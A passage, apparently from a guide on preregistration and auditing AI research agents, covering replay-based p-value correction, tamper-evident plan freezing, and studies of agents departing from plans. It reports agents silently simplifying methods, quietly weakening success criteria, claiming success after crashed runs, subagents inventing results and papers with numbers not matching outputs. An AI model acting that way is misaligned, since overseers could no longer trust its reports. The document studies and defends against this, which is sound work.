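Nobody can wipe a human analyst's memory and ask them to start again on slightly different data. With an agent this is easy, and Gunsilius and colleagues use it to estimate how strongly the agent's choice depended on the result:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports an analysis, its p-value and the code.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples of the data and runs that code on each. Some subsamples give a p-value at or below the reported one and go into a "favourable" group. The rest go into an "unfavourable" group.
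3. Fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt and no memory of the first run, each analyse one subsample from scratch.
4. Each copy states which statistical model and hypothesis it settled on. Only then does it see the original agent's description and judge whether the two match.
5. The researcher compares how often the copies chose the original analysis in each group.

If the agent would have chosen the analysis whatever its result, the two rates will be about equal and the p-value needs no adjustment. But if it chose the analysis mainly when the result was favourable, the p-value must be adjusted upward.

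Bayes' rule gives the size of the correction. Call the reported analysis q and its p-value u. The researcher needs to know how often q would give a p-value of u or lower if it had no real effect to find, counting only the datasets on which the agent picks q:

P(p ≤ u | agent picks q) = P(p ≤ u) × P(agent picks q | p ≤ u) / P(agent picks q)

With no real effect, P(p ≤ u) is simply u. The remaining fraction is the *selection multiplier*, λ, which is the agent's rate of picking q on favourable datasets divided by its rate on all datasets. So:

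corrected p-value = u × λ

Suppose an agent reports p = 0.03. It picks this analysis on 48% of datasets where the p-value is 0.03 or lower and on about 19% of the others. Only 3% of datasets give a p-value that low, so the agent picks the analysis on 0.03 × 48% + 0.97 × 19%, or about 20%, of all datasets. The multiplier is 48/20 = 2.4 and the corrected p-value is 0.03 × 2.4 = 0.072, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

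In a real case with almost the same multiplier, the finding stayed statistically significant. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna survey data on immigration and support for welfare, the subject of Brady and Finnigan's paper, and asked for the most compelling finding. The agent ran the same regression on six outcomes and chose the one about government responsibility for the unemployed because "it has the clearest negative estimate". After the first regression, it had noted that running the others was a "breadth check" and not driven by results. Replays suggest that the results did influence its analysis, since copies of the agent chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and on 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. This gives a multiplier of 2.42, which raised the p-value from 0.0123 to 0.0299.

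An agent's behaviour on one task is a poor guide to whether its results on another need correcting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported a false effect in 74% of the simulated trials, but on the minimum-wage data it had a multiplier of almost exactly 1. In that task it looked at about 30 results and declined to lead with the most striking one because doing so "would overstate the evidence".

With 640 replays per dataset, the correction cut GPT-6-Luna's false-positive rate on the simulated trials from 98% to 5.1%. But letting the agent choose and correcting afterwards detected fewer true effects than a test fixed in advance. When Gunsilius and colleagues made the programme raise employment by 6.2 percentage points, a fixed test of employment detected the effect in 79% of datasets, while the replay method, with 240 replays, detected it in about half. For an effect of 9.6 points, the rates were 99% and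 88%. This comparison slightly favours the fixed test, because it assumes that whoever wrote the plan knew which outcome to look at.

The method also rests on several assumptions. The researcher must not have revised the prompt after seeing results, because the method can replay the agent but not the researcher. The data must consist of independent units, such as people, so that a subsample resembles a smaller fresh dataset. The agent must favour good-looking results about as strongly on a subsample as on the full data, and it must choose the original analysis often enough to estimate the rates. In 19 of 99 simulated trials, no replay chose it. Finally, the code must do what the agent says it does, and the agents must describe and compare their analyses accurately. Gunsilius and colleagues call this last assumption "trust your agent", which is a problem for people who want to check the agent's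 work.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose replay as an alternative to full pre-specification. They agree that specifying the whole analysis in the prompt would avoid the problem, but argue that it would also remove the flexibility that makes agents useful. Replay suits large datasets with many independent units. The sycophancy experiment yields only eight rates, one per training run, which is far too few to subsample, so a frozen plan is the more practical protection for experiments like it.

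### How to freeze a plan

The simplest way to freeze a plan is to deposit it in a public registry such as the Open Science Framework, which keeps a dated copy that the team can't alter. Filling in a web form for each experiment becomes tedious when agents run several a day, but software can automate most of it. For example, the Python package *prereg* freezes a plan with a single command.

The team first saves the plan in a version-control repository, which keeps every saved version of a project's files. The package then stores a hash of the whole plan file beside the plan, with the time and that version's identifier, so any later change to the plan will show. The team can freeze other files with the plan, such as the analysis settings.

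A hash stored in the team's own repository proves little by itself, because anyone with write access, which may include the executor, can rewrite the repository's history, including the dates. *prereg* therefore also sends the hash to OpenTimestamps, which enters it into the Bitcoin blockchain, usually within a few hours. The team can't backdate a Bitcoin block, so the plan must have existed by the date of the block. Only the hash leaves the team's computer, so the plan can stay confidential.

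Later notes go into a separate log. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so deleting or rewording an entry breaks the chain from that point on. Removing the last entry would not break the chain, so the package also stores the number of entries.

A timestamp shows that a plan existed by a certain date, but not that it was the only one. A team could timestamp twenty plans with different predictions and later reveal only the one that fits the results. An entry in a public registry is therefore better evidence than a private hash, at least if outsiders can see everything the team has registered.

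A frozen plan also doesn't show which runs took place. An executor could train eight models, discard two because of their results and train two replacements. A *manifest*, a list of every run made in advance, makes such a substitution visible. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) used one to study why AI agents fail at long computer-security tasks. Their manifest gave each run's task, random seed, model, limits and experimental condition, and they fixed the order of the runs beforehand. A separate approval record tied the manifest to one version of the code. The software checked hashes of the important inputs and would not start if any had changed.

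Shao and colleagues recorded each run's progress in a ledger that allowed additions but no overwriting. In one of their studies, a fault in the experimental software ended seven of the 276 planned runs early. The researchers recorded these as equipment failures, separate from runs in which the agent failed at the task, and did not rerun or replace them. Five of the seven came from the same experimental condition. Readers can judge whether that matters, which they could not have done if the software had retried the runs until they finished and left no record of the failures.

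For the sycophancy experiment, the manifest would have only eight lines, one for each seed in each arm. The plan allows the executor to restart a crashed run once with the same seed. This does no harm, because the team set the rule in advance and each restart will appear in the log.

### Registering after a secret trial run

These precautions can prove when a plan existed, but not that nobody had already run the experiment. This hardly matters in a clinical trial, since a team can't recruit several hundred patients in secret, look at the outcome and then start again. But the sycophancy experiment takes at most 40 GPU-hours, so someone could run it over a weekend with several filter thresholds, find that 0.8 works best and delete the files. They could then register a plan that specifies 0.8 and run the experiment again with the same seeds, and every hash and timestamp would be genuine.

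*prereg* has the author declare what they had seen when they froze the plan, on a scale from "nothing run" to "results seen". If the project has a ledger of past runs, the package rejects any declaration inconsistent with it. This catches honest mistakes, but the ledger doesn't include runs made on another computer.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose running the final experiment on a model that does not exist yet. The proposal is meant for studies that use a language model to label or generate data, in which a researcher can adjust the prompt until the model gives the desired answer. The researcher may experiment freely on current models, but then registers the full procedure and a rule for which future models are eligible, for instance by model family, price or minimum benchmark score. An outsider should be able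 to apply the rule to any new release. When the first eligible model comes out, the researcher runs the registered procedure on it and reports the result.

The protocol assumes that a prompt that misleads one model will often fail to mislead the next. Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models had to say which of 100 scientific peer reviews were written by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the right answer was none. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs, so any finding that people ate less on the second day was false. The researchers tried 11 configurations (combinations of prompt and settings) on 20 models from four companies. They counted a false finding if a model labelled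 at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of pairs.

For each false finding, they checked whether the same configuration also produced one on the next model released. It did not do so in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (72.7%). They also registered the experiment itself on March 25, 2026, and waited. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven configurations that had produced false findings on the previous model, six did not produce them on Grok 4.20.

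In the diary task, the safeguard's 27% failure rate may be little more than chance. A model that guessed at random would pick the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. Across all the usable combinations of model and configuration that Thomas and colleagues report, about 24% reached that threshold. Knowing that a configuration had worked on the current model therefore gave a dishonest researcher almost no advantage on the next one. The advantage was larger in the review task, where 26% of false findings carried over, compared with about 12% across all combinations.

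A cunning researcher could get somewhat more false findings past the protocol, for example by registering the configuration with the most extreme result so far. Even so, the protocol stopped at least 60% of false findings under the two such strategies that Thomas and colleagues tried. It stopped at least half when they looked at one company's models at a time, though some of those samples were very small. The protocol did not seem to hide real effects. When the researchers built a true difference into the diary data, a test of the next model detected it about as often as a second test of the same model did.

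Waiting for a better model would not have been enough, because four of the six models released after the registration gave a false finding under at least one of the 11 configurations. A researcher who was free to search could still have found one. Someone could also register many plans and mention only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues point out that registries have some defences against this, since AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate entries and the Open Science Framework makes plans public after a set period.

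The median wait for a new model was about ten days, which is short for an academic paper but long for an agent that finishes the experiment in an afternoon. The evidence also comes from only two yes-or-no tasks with simple cut-offs. The method doesn't suit questions about a particular model, because a company that wants to know whether its new chatbot is honest can't find out by testing the next one. If the sycophancy team's claim is about filtering in general, the team could use the protocol by registering a rule for which future open model to fine-tune.

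A team that can't wait could get part of the same protection by using random seeds that don't exist when it registers the plan, such as seeds computed from the first Bitcoin block after registration. The team might still have learned from a secret trial which filter threshold suits this model and these questions, but not which seeds would happen to give favorable results.

### Whether freezing helps human researchers

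Economics is a useful comparison because researchers there can register a trial without a detailed plan. The American Economic Association's registry asks for basic information and lets researchers decide whether to attach a pre-analysis plan, which states their hypotheses and how they will test them. About half attach one, and nobody checks its quality. For *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024), Brodeur, Cook and colleagues collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Researchers had preregistered 83 of these trials, 44 of them with an analysis plan.

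One method used by Brodeur and colleagues compares the number of results just above and just below the threshold for significance. The two numbers should be similar if nothing was manipulated. A surplus just above the threshold suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses until the results were significant, or that journals preferred papers with significant results. Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that preregistration alone reduced the surplus, but trials with an analysis plan had a smaller one around the 5% threshold. The date on a registration therefore seems to matter much less than the detail in the plan. With agents, the date is also easy to supply, since software can accurately timestamp even a plan that rules out almost nothing.

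The method can't separate the behaviour of researchers from that of journals, and it misses manipulation that pushes a result well past the threshold. Randomised trials in economics already showed little manipulation, which leaves less for a plan to improve. The definition of preregistration was also broad enough to include trials registered at any time before they ended, and only 29 articles described trials registered before they began.

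Brodeur and colleagues wrote their own plan after collecting the test statistics but, by their account, before analysing them. Because they could not prove this, they ask readers to treat their study as exploratory. They also warn that the benefit might not last if journals made analysis plans compulsory, because researchers who write a detailed plan by choice may be more careful in other ways too.

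## How executors depart from the plan

Executors may depart from a plan even after it is frozen. Human researchers who publish results after posting a dated public plan usually depart from it somewhere, and they rarely tell readers about every change. AI agents depart from plans too, partly for the same reasons and partly because of how agents work.

### Departures by human researchers

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every clinical trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, had endorsed CONSORT, a guideline that requires authors to report every planned outcome and declare any changes. For each trial, the team took the planned outcomes from a protocol or registry entry dated before the trial began and looked for them in the published article.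 They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the trial's authors had declared the change.

Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) broke the guideline in some way. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes, which are the main measures a trial sets out to test, and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 outcomes that were not in the plans, an average of more than five per trial, without declaring them as new.

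The 87% includes minor lapses, since missing one secondary outcome out of a dozen was enough to count. More worryingly, 13 trials (19%) left at least one planned primary outcome unreported. Goldacre and colleagues also cite an earlier review, which found that switching outcomes favoured significant results in about half the trials where researchers could assess its effect.

Checking a trial took between one and seven hours, far less work than running one. The team later learned of only two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies it had recorded, so outsiders can do this kind of checking accurately. Getting the articles corrected was harder. The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters, with two journals rejecting every letter they received.

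*Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined the 23 articles that earned a "Preregistered" badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. These articles had 38 plans. The researchers set 11 aside because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan, or because the plan lacked basic details such as the statistical analysis. They compared the other 27 with the published studies on six points, including the hypothesis, the sample size and the rules for excluding participants. Two studies followed their plans on every point, and one disclosed all its deviations. The other 24 had at least one deviation that the article did not fully disclose, most often in the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the exclusion rules (12).

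Claesen and colleagues do not take this as evidence of manipulation. When they asked the original researchers about the discrepancies, some said that a journal's reviewers had suggested the change. Others had considered a detail too trivial to mention, such as removing duplicate responses from the same internet address. The raters recorded no deviation whenever there was reasonable doubt, so a study with a vague plan could be rated as having no deviations.

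The sample was small and came from preregistration's early years in psychology, but larger studies have found much the same. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles. More than half of the studies left out a planned hypothesis, more than half added one, and 18% changed the direction of a prediction. Van den Akker and colleagues also found frequent undisclosed deviations in their 300 psychology studies. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that only 15 of 92 published studies with preregistered recordings of the brain's electrical activity fully followed their plans. An AI executor could therefore depart from its plan quite often and still do no worse than the human researchers in these studies.

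### Thirty reproductions by an AI system

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, had ABE-Ralph, an agent system that runs on Claude, reproduce 30 well-known machine learning methods in one run each. At the start of a run, the system reads a file that lists the original paper's claims, datasets, baselines and measures, along with a computing budget. This file serves as the plan, and the system later checks the numbers, reasoning and code against it.

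Thirteen runs passed every check. The other 17 had 33 failures between them, which Yu and colleagues sort into five kinds:

- *Incomplete execution* (16 runs): the agent stops early but treats the experiment as finished. One run was meant to show that DDIM, a way of generating images, is faster than an older method. It completed 4 of 12 planned conditions and never ran the older method.
- *Silent protocol degradation* (6 runs): the agent changes the set-up to get around an obstacle. PEGASUS is a summarisation model that owes its performance to long pretraining. When the pretrained model failed to download, the agent trained one from scratch on 50,000 examples and compared that with its rivals.
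- *Method integrity collapse* (5 runs): the agent drops the core of the method or replaces it with something trivial. One run was meant to test a system that looks up documents and then writes an answer from them. The text generator failed to compile, so the agent replaced it with a program that looked for exactly matching strings. The scores came out as expected, although the agent had trained nothing.
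- *Scale-driven conclusion inversion* (4 runs): the code works, but the experiment is too small to show the method's advantage, and the result contradicts the original paper. With little training data, a shallower version of U-Net, a network that outlines structures in medical images, did better than the full version.
- *Quantitative key mismatch* (2 runs): the results are in the output file under the wrong name. In one run the agent wrote "acc" in some places and "accuracy" in others, and the checking program missed the numbers.

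The clearest false report came from an experiment on PPO, an algorithm that learns by trial and error. The plan included tests on simulated robots, which need continuous control of their joints. All nine runs of these tests crashed. The agent still reported success at continuous control, based on a much simpler task in which the program balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right.

The count of 17 flawed runs out of 30 gives only a rough estimate of the true rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 73% even if the 30 were a random sample of such tasks. Yu and colleagues also devised the failure categories themselves, and their software sorts failures into these categories partly by searching for phrases such as "from scratch" and "substituted".

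Some of the failures are not departures from a plan. In one run, unstable training eliminated the improvement the original paper reported. That is an unsuccessful replication, but it appears under "method integrity collapse". The U-Net result may be what any faithful small experiment would show. The one plan the paper prints in full, written by GPT-4.1, specifies a reduced-scale reproduction in at most 18 hours on a laptop's graphics card. If the other plans were similar, many of the incomplete runs may have had plans that nobody could complete.

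The paper also contradicts itself in places. Its appendix gives a different account of the document-lookup run. In that account, the text generator was working but answered from memory whenever the lookup failed. The paper also lists another run as clean but uses it as an example of mislabelled results.

The individual case notes are more useful than the totals. Excluding the unstable training run, they describe ten runs in which the agent changed the method or set-up, or skipped a comparison that the main claim depended on. That is a third of the runs, which is still a lot given that each agent had a written specification.

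### Extra analyses and looser verdicts

An executor can also depart from a plan by doing more than it specifies. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the number of planned and executed analyses in their study of immigration and support for social policy, using 20 runs of each agent and 20 human teams. They calculated the number of planned analyses by multiplying the number of outcomes in the plan by the number of immigration measures. Human teams planned about 10 analyses on average and ran 1.8 times as many. Claude Code planned about 20 and ran 2.6 times as many, exceeding the plan in every run. Codex planned about 19 and ran about 18.

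The average overstates how closely Codex followed its plans. Every Codex plan implied at least 14 analyses, but three runs had only two each and the largest had 58. Claude Code's surplus probably overstates how far it went beyond its plans, because the count of planned analyses leaves out robustness checks that a plan describes only in words. Eighteen of Claude Code's 20 plans included repeating the analysis with one country left out at a time, a check that adds many models.

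Extra analyses do little harm if the conclusion still depends on the planned ones. Under neutral instructions, Claude Code ran dozens of extra models and still rarely found support for the hypothesis. Telling it to select favourable results raised the share of runs in which it reported support from 10% to 90%. The share of its estimates that were significant in the predicted direction rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, which is within the range of chance variation.

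Claude Code mostly did this by leaving the decision rule out of its plan, but in three runs it loosened the standard more openly. In one, it decided after seeing the results that 16 of 18 effects pointing the right way was enough. In another, its main specification called for a test on a combined index of all the outcomes, but when that test was not significant, the agent used a looser count of individual results instead. In the third, it accepted a p-value of 0.10. Only 2 of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, compared with 10 under neutral instructions. A reviewer who compared only the regression results would have noticed almost none of these changes.

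### Why agents depart from plans

The right remedy for a departure depends on its cause, and different causes can produce departures that look alike.

#### A blocked step and pressure to finish

*AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system in which separate agents plan experiments, write the code and audit the results. Over three months, the system went through thousands of rounds of this work in more than ten scientific fields. The paper lists the failures but doesn't count them. One is the "implementation drift" that Trehan and Chopra also reported. When the coding agent hits an obstacle, it tends to simplify the method instead of looking for the bug. If a training loop times out, for example, the agent decides that training takes too long and substitutes something simpler without telling the agent that planned the experiment.

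Yu and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they gave Claude Code the same specifications without the rest of their system. Claude Code often removed parts of a network or lowered the image resolution to get a program to finish, but they don't report exact figures.

Sometimes the agent changes the definition of success instead of the method. In Sun and colleagues' system, one success rate rose from zero to 100% because an agent quietly weakened the criterion. One of Yu and colleagues' runs was meant to show that SimCLR, a way of learning from unlabelled images, beats earlier methods. The agent queued the comparison methods but never ran them, and concluded that SimCLR performed "above chance".

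An agent that runs out of memory or time can stop with the experiment incomplete, or it can cut something and carry on. If the task requires a finished product, the agent can deliver one only by cutting something. A plan can reduce the pressure to do so by making "stopped, for this reason" an acceptable result. That will not always be enough, since the agent in *On ML Experiments* used synthetic data when a download failed, despite explicit instructions.

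#### Requirements lost over a long run

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. On a long task, the software around it periodically condenses the earlier work into a summary, which may leave out details of the plan.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example from The AI Scientist, an early automated research system. The plan was to run cross-validation, which tests a model on different parts of the data, with several values of a setting called k. After revisions, the code effectively tested only one value, but the write-up still described them all. The departure was visible only in the code and its output, so comparing the write-up with the plan would not have revealed it.

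Agents also lose track of simpler rules. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use to write a conference paper. They did this for two research questions, each taken from a human-written paper that was not yet published. The instructions limited the paper to nine pages, set a minimum time for exploration and provided a credit for a paid reviewing tool. The agents acknowledged the rules early on but later ignored them. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, and only one agent used the credit. One agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five.

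A written rule can lose its effect without being forgotten. *The Safeguards Have to Run* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes using an autonomous research program to build software that recognises songs in live recordings of the band Goose. In the first attempt, the program treated the first and last ninety seconds of every track as composed music and the middle as improvisation, which was wrong for many songs. The written method for the second attempt ruled out this assumption and reserved all 25 recordings of five songs for a final test.

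The new code used the ninety-second rule again, probably because the old project was still available for reference. The program also opened 22 of the 25 reserved recordings while it was still choosing its method. A label in a data file marked them as reserved, but nothing stopped the program from opening them. This is one person's project, but the problem could easily arise elsewhere, because agents often start from existing code, which may contain choices that the new plan forbids.

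Such a change can also be very small. ml-lab's *v4*, a short project report, describes an experiment with a locked preregistration. Code changes during the experiment made it measure something slightly different from what the plan specified. The difference was too subtle for the code review to catch, but it would have invalidated the result if nobody had corrected it.

#### Ambiguity in the plan

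An executor may follow the plan as it understands it, while a reviewer interprets the plan differently. The four undocumented choices in the immigration paper caused such mismatches.

One of Yu and colleagues' cases may belong here too. The agent had to test the language model BERT on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, but reported results for only one of them, a sentiment task called SST-2. Yu and colleagues classify this as a collapse of the method, because the agent chose its own task instead of the ones specified in the BERT paper. Depending on how precisely its instructions named the tasks, the agent may instead have just left the others unfinished.

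People disagree about such cases even after discussing them. After Claesen and colleagues corresponded with the original researchers, the two sides still disagreed on 8 of 162 judgements, mostly about sample size. One researcher argued that online recruitment platforms always supply slightly more participants than requested. Asking an executor to list its deviations will not reveal departures of this kind, because the executor does not read the plan in a way that makes them deviations.

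#### A tendency to please

Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a subtler prompt than the explicit instruction to favour the hypothesis. It told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and favoured tougher immigration laws. Verdicts favouring the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could be chance. The average estimates did not change. Among the human teams, those opposed to immigration found significant negative effects slightly more often than neutral teams did (28% against 25%).

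A stated opinion therefore influenced these agents much less than a direct request did, and Codex mostly resisted even the request. This makes the supervisor's instructions a likely source of bias. A message sent halfway through a run, such as "see if you can get this to work", could undermine a neutral plan, so the run record should include every message to the agent.

Agents can also report results more positively than the data justify, even when nobody has asked for good news. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, an agent treated a quick test on five episodes as a finished result. In another, a robot-control model's training error fell from 0.37 to 0.09 and the agent reported that the model was learning, although its success rate at the task was still zero. The cause might be a habit of pleasing people or just poor judgement about evidence.

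### Two projects in which the agents reported honestly

Kirgis and colleagues' two projects provide the best evidence against a pessimistic view of agents' honesty. The researchers read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had saved to the project, and found no sign that an agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments or data to make a conclusion more convincing. The agents started with ambitious claims and gave them up when the evidence contradicted them.

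In one project, on the personas a language model can adopt, the agent hoped to show that traits trained in one setting spread to other behaviour. An early test showed no such effect, so the agent dropped the claim. Later it compared its method with a rival given the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's new main claim. In the other project, the agent looked for a way to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training set. It had reached a negative conclusion when a further experiment appeared to reverse it. A positive finding would have made a more attractive paper, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

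Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators for predictions beforehand. Seven of the eleven who answered on this point expected the agents to cherry-pick results or to try analyses until one was significant. In a further run, GPT-5.6 Sol worked on the second question through Codex, and it also registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding.

The main agent in each project could delegate work to subagents, and the researchers found five instances in which a subagent invented or misrepresented results. The main agents had instructions to double-check this work and caught all five, so none of the false results reached the final papers. A system without that instruction might have published them.

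The conditions also favoured honesty. Nobody had asked for a particular finding, and the agents knew that reviewers would judge the paper. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, and the agents usually responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims. By contrast, the prompt in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment asked for a favourable result, and many of Yu and colleagues' runs had too small a budget for the task. Three runs are too few to show that misreporting is rare.

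An agent can report its data accurately and still draw too strong a conclusion. In the second project, the agent tested a handful of possible warning signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could be useful. One of the human authors who graded the paper called this "a huge leap". Some of Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators also thought that settling on a negative result so early was similar to gaming the task. The same agents ignored the rules on page limits and exploration time, so an agent that reports its results honestly may still depart from the plan.

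### Signs that a supervisor can look for

Many departures leave traces while the work is still under way. The table lists possible signs, based on the cases above. No study has tested how reliably these signs indicate real departures.

| Departure | Possible sign |
|---|---|
| The agent simplifies or replaces the method | An error, timeout or failed download in the log, followed by a rewritten script, a new data source or a surprisingly fast run |
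| The agent leaves the experiment unfinished | Baselines still in the queue, or fewer completed runs than the plan requires, when the agent starts writing the paper |
| The agent loses a requirement | Settings in the code that differ from the plan, or a long stretch of work in which the agent never reopens the plan |
| The agent uses reserved data early | Any access to those files before the method is final |
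| The agent reads the plan differently | A number of cases or runs that differs from what the supervisor expected, or that changes when the agent repeats the analysis |
| The agent loosens the success criterion | A sudden jump in the score with no matching improvement in the method, or a threshold that first appears after the results |
| The agent favours a wanted conclusion | A verdict that does not quote the plan's decision rule, or one that relies on an analysis outside the plan |

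Most of these signs are in the logs, the code and the files, so a supervisor who reads only the agent's progress reports will miss them. Sun and colleagues describe a particularly deceptive kind of report, in which an agent announces after several failures that the project is ready to be written up. In their experience, the key experiments were often still unfinished.

They rate the quiet simplification of a method as "partially visible" because the change goes unreported, but a second agent with no memory of the work can find it by reading all the project's files. Every agent in their system missed other problems. In one robotics experiment, the trained controller never touched the target object in 1,280 attempts, yet every attempt was reported as completing normally. In other experiments, videos showed grippers closing on empty air, and the agent still treated the runs as valid. A person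 watching one of those videos would have seen the problem immediately, so it is worth checking a few raw outputs even when the summary seems fine.

Checking a run early also helps. Sun and colleagues' agents would submit a job that should take five hours and return five hours later to find that it had crashed within seconds. By then much of the time is gone and the agent still has to deliver a result, which is when it is most likely to take a shortcut. A supervisor who checks after the first few minutes can fix the fault or approve a change to the plan before the agent improvises one.

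The signs will also produce false alarms. An error followed by a rewritten script may be an ordinary bug fix, and a run may finish early because it ran on a faster machine. To tell false alarms from real departures, the supervisor has to compare the changes in the script with the plan.

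## Checking the finished work against the plan

During a run, a supervisor can only follow up whatever looks odd. Once the run is over, a checker can go through the whole plan and compare each part with the run record. The checker may be a person, a program or another AI agent, but the procedure is the same:

1. Split the plan into single commitments, each of which the executor could break while keeping the rest. "Use seeds 1 to 4 in each arm and report all eight runs" contains two, because an executor could use the right seeds and then leave out a run.
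2. For each commitment, name the evidence in the run record that would look different if the executor had broken it.
3. Compare the evidence with the commitment, and note the file and line so that someone else can repeat the comparison.
4. Classify the commitment as kept, broken or impossible to tell. If the executor broke it, note whether anyone approved an amendment and whether the difference could change the conclusion.
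5. Look for each difference in the final report, and mark any that it doesn't mention as silent.

The team should do the first two steps while it is writing the plan, because the executor has to know what to save. If the executor saves only each model's sycophancy rate, nobody can later find out how it counted refusals. The checker should also work from the report back to the plan, to find analyses that the plan doesn't contain. This is how Goldacre and colleagues found the undeclared outcomes in clinical trials.

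The fifth step is easier if the executor has to fill in a table with one row per commitment. BITSS, a Berkeley group that promotes open social science, reports in *Research-grade AI* that most results from preregistered studies never reach the published paper. The group ran a randomised trial of a standardised reporting template and found that the template helped.

### Five commitments from the sycophancy plan

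Suppose an executor has finished the experiment on filtering sycophantic conversations out of a chatbot's training data and reports that the filter lowered the rate of sycophantic answers by 7.0 percentage points. The table compares five commitments from the plan with an invented run record.

| Commitment | Evidence | What the checker finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove only the conversations that score above 0.8 | Classifier scores and the filtered training file | 2,140 conversations score above 0.8, and exactly those are missing from the file | Kept |
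| For the baseline, remove the same number at random | Baseline training file | The file contains all 20,000 conversations, and the report mentions only "unfiltered data" | Broken, silent |
| Use seeds 1 to 4 in each arm, and restart a crashed run at most once | Manifest and the computing cluster's list of jobs | There were nine jobs, because one run crashed and the executor restarted it with the same seed | Kept |
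| Count refusals as not sycophantic | Raw answers, the judge's labels and the scoring script | The script leaves refusals out of the total, and a footnote in the report mentions this | Broken, disclosed |
| Compute no sycophancy rates until all eight models have answered every question | File creation times and the command log | The judge model labelled four models' answers before the other four finished training, and the log is too sparse to show whether the executor computed a rate | Impossible to tell |

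The most serious problem is that the baseline models trained on 20,000 conversations and the filtered models on 17,860, although the plan required equal numbers. The term "unfiltered data" in the report is accurate, but it would also describe a random subset of the original conversations, so a reader would have no reason to suspect a mismatch. Rewording the report won't fix the experiment. The team needs four new baseline runs, which should take about half of the original computing time.

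The refusals are easier to correct. Suppose the baseline models averaged 88 sycophantic answers and 3 refusals out of 293, and the filtered models averaged 59 and 40. If refusals are counted as the plan requires, the sycophancy rate falls by about 9.9 points, instead of the 7.0 in the report. The executor's deviation weakened the evidence for the team's hypothesis, but the checker should still record it, because the same standard should apply whichever result a deviation favors.

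Nobody can now determine whether the executor looked at results early. Counting the commitment not to do so as kept would reward executors for keeping poor records, so the checker should list it separately. In the next experiment, the software could withhold the judge's labels until all eight sets of answers exist.

### What the report leaves out

Anyone who read only the report would have learned about the refusals and nothing else. Someone has to open the files to check the other commitments.

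The code shows how the executor produced a number. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) gives an example from a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents, run by 35 laboratories, wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. One laboratory founded a journal with AI referees and an AI editor. When the referees stopped because their computing credit had run out, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key, a prompt gave the model the functions it was meant to discover, and a script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer.

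The editor then posted a warning, which prompted a different agent to check its own paper. The agent found that some of the benchmark's answers had leaked into the experiment, so it withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy dropped from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

The code in the project folder may not be the version that produced the results, so the executor should store the code's hash with every output. Logs show the order of events, such as a failed download followed by a new data source. To find runs missing from the report, the checker needs a complete list, preferably from the cluster's scheduler or the bill, which the executor can't edit. If the eight reported runs account for 36 GPU-hours and the bill is for 60, the checker should ask what happened in the other 24.

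In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared reviews with and without access to such files. Three agents (Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code) wrote 117 computer science papers, taking each from first idea to finished manuscript. An automated reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10. Human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, averaged 5.42 on the same scale.

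The three agents then reviewed all the papers with read-only access to the code and logs. Claude Code's average score fell by 0.85 and Codex's by 0.42, which nearly closed the gap between them. The reviewers changed along with the evidence, so some of the drop may be due to harsher reviewers.

Zhang and colleagues also inspected every paper and its files themselves. Reported results did not match the underlying output in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. No reader could have found these mismatches from the manuscripts alone, because an invented number looks the same as a real one. The rates may be out of date, since newer models have replaced the ones in the study.

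Checking that a paper's numbers match the files is not enough if the numbers measure the wrong thing. Rasheed and colleagues discuss a project in which The AI Scientist set out to train a model with fewer resources without losing accuracy. Its method increased both accuracy and resource use, but the paper presented this as improved training efficiency, with accuracy as the main evidence. The paper was internally consistent, which is what the system's reviewer checked. Someone checking it against the plan would have looked first at resource use.

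### ABE-Ralph's contract and its three checks

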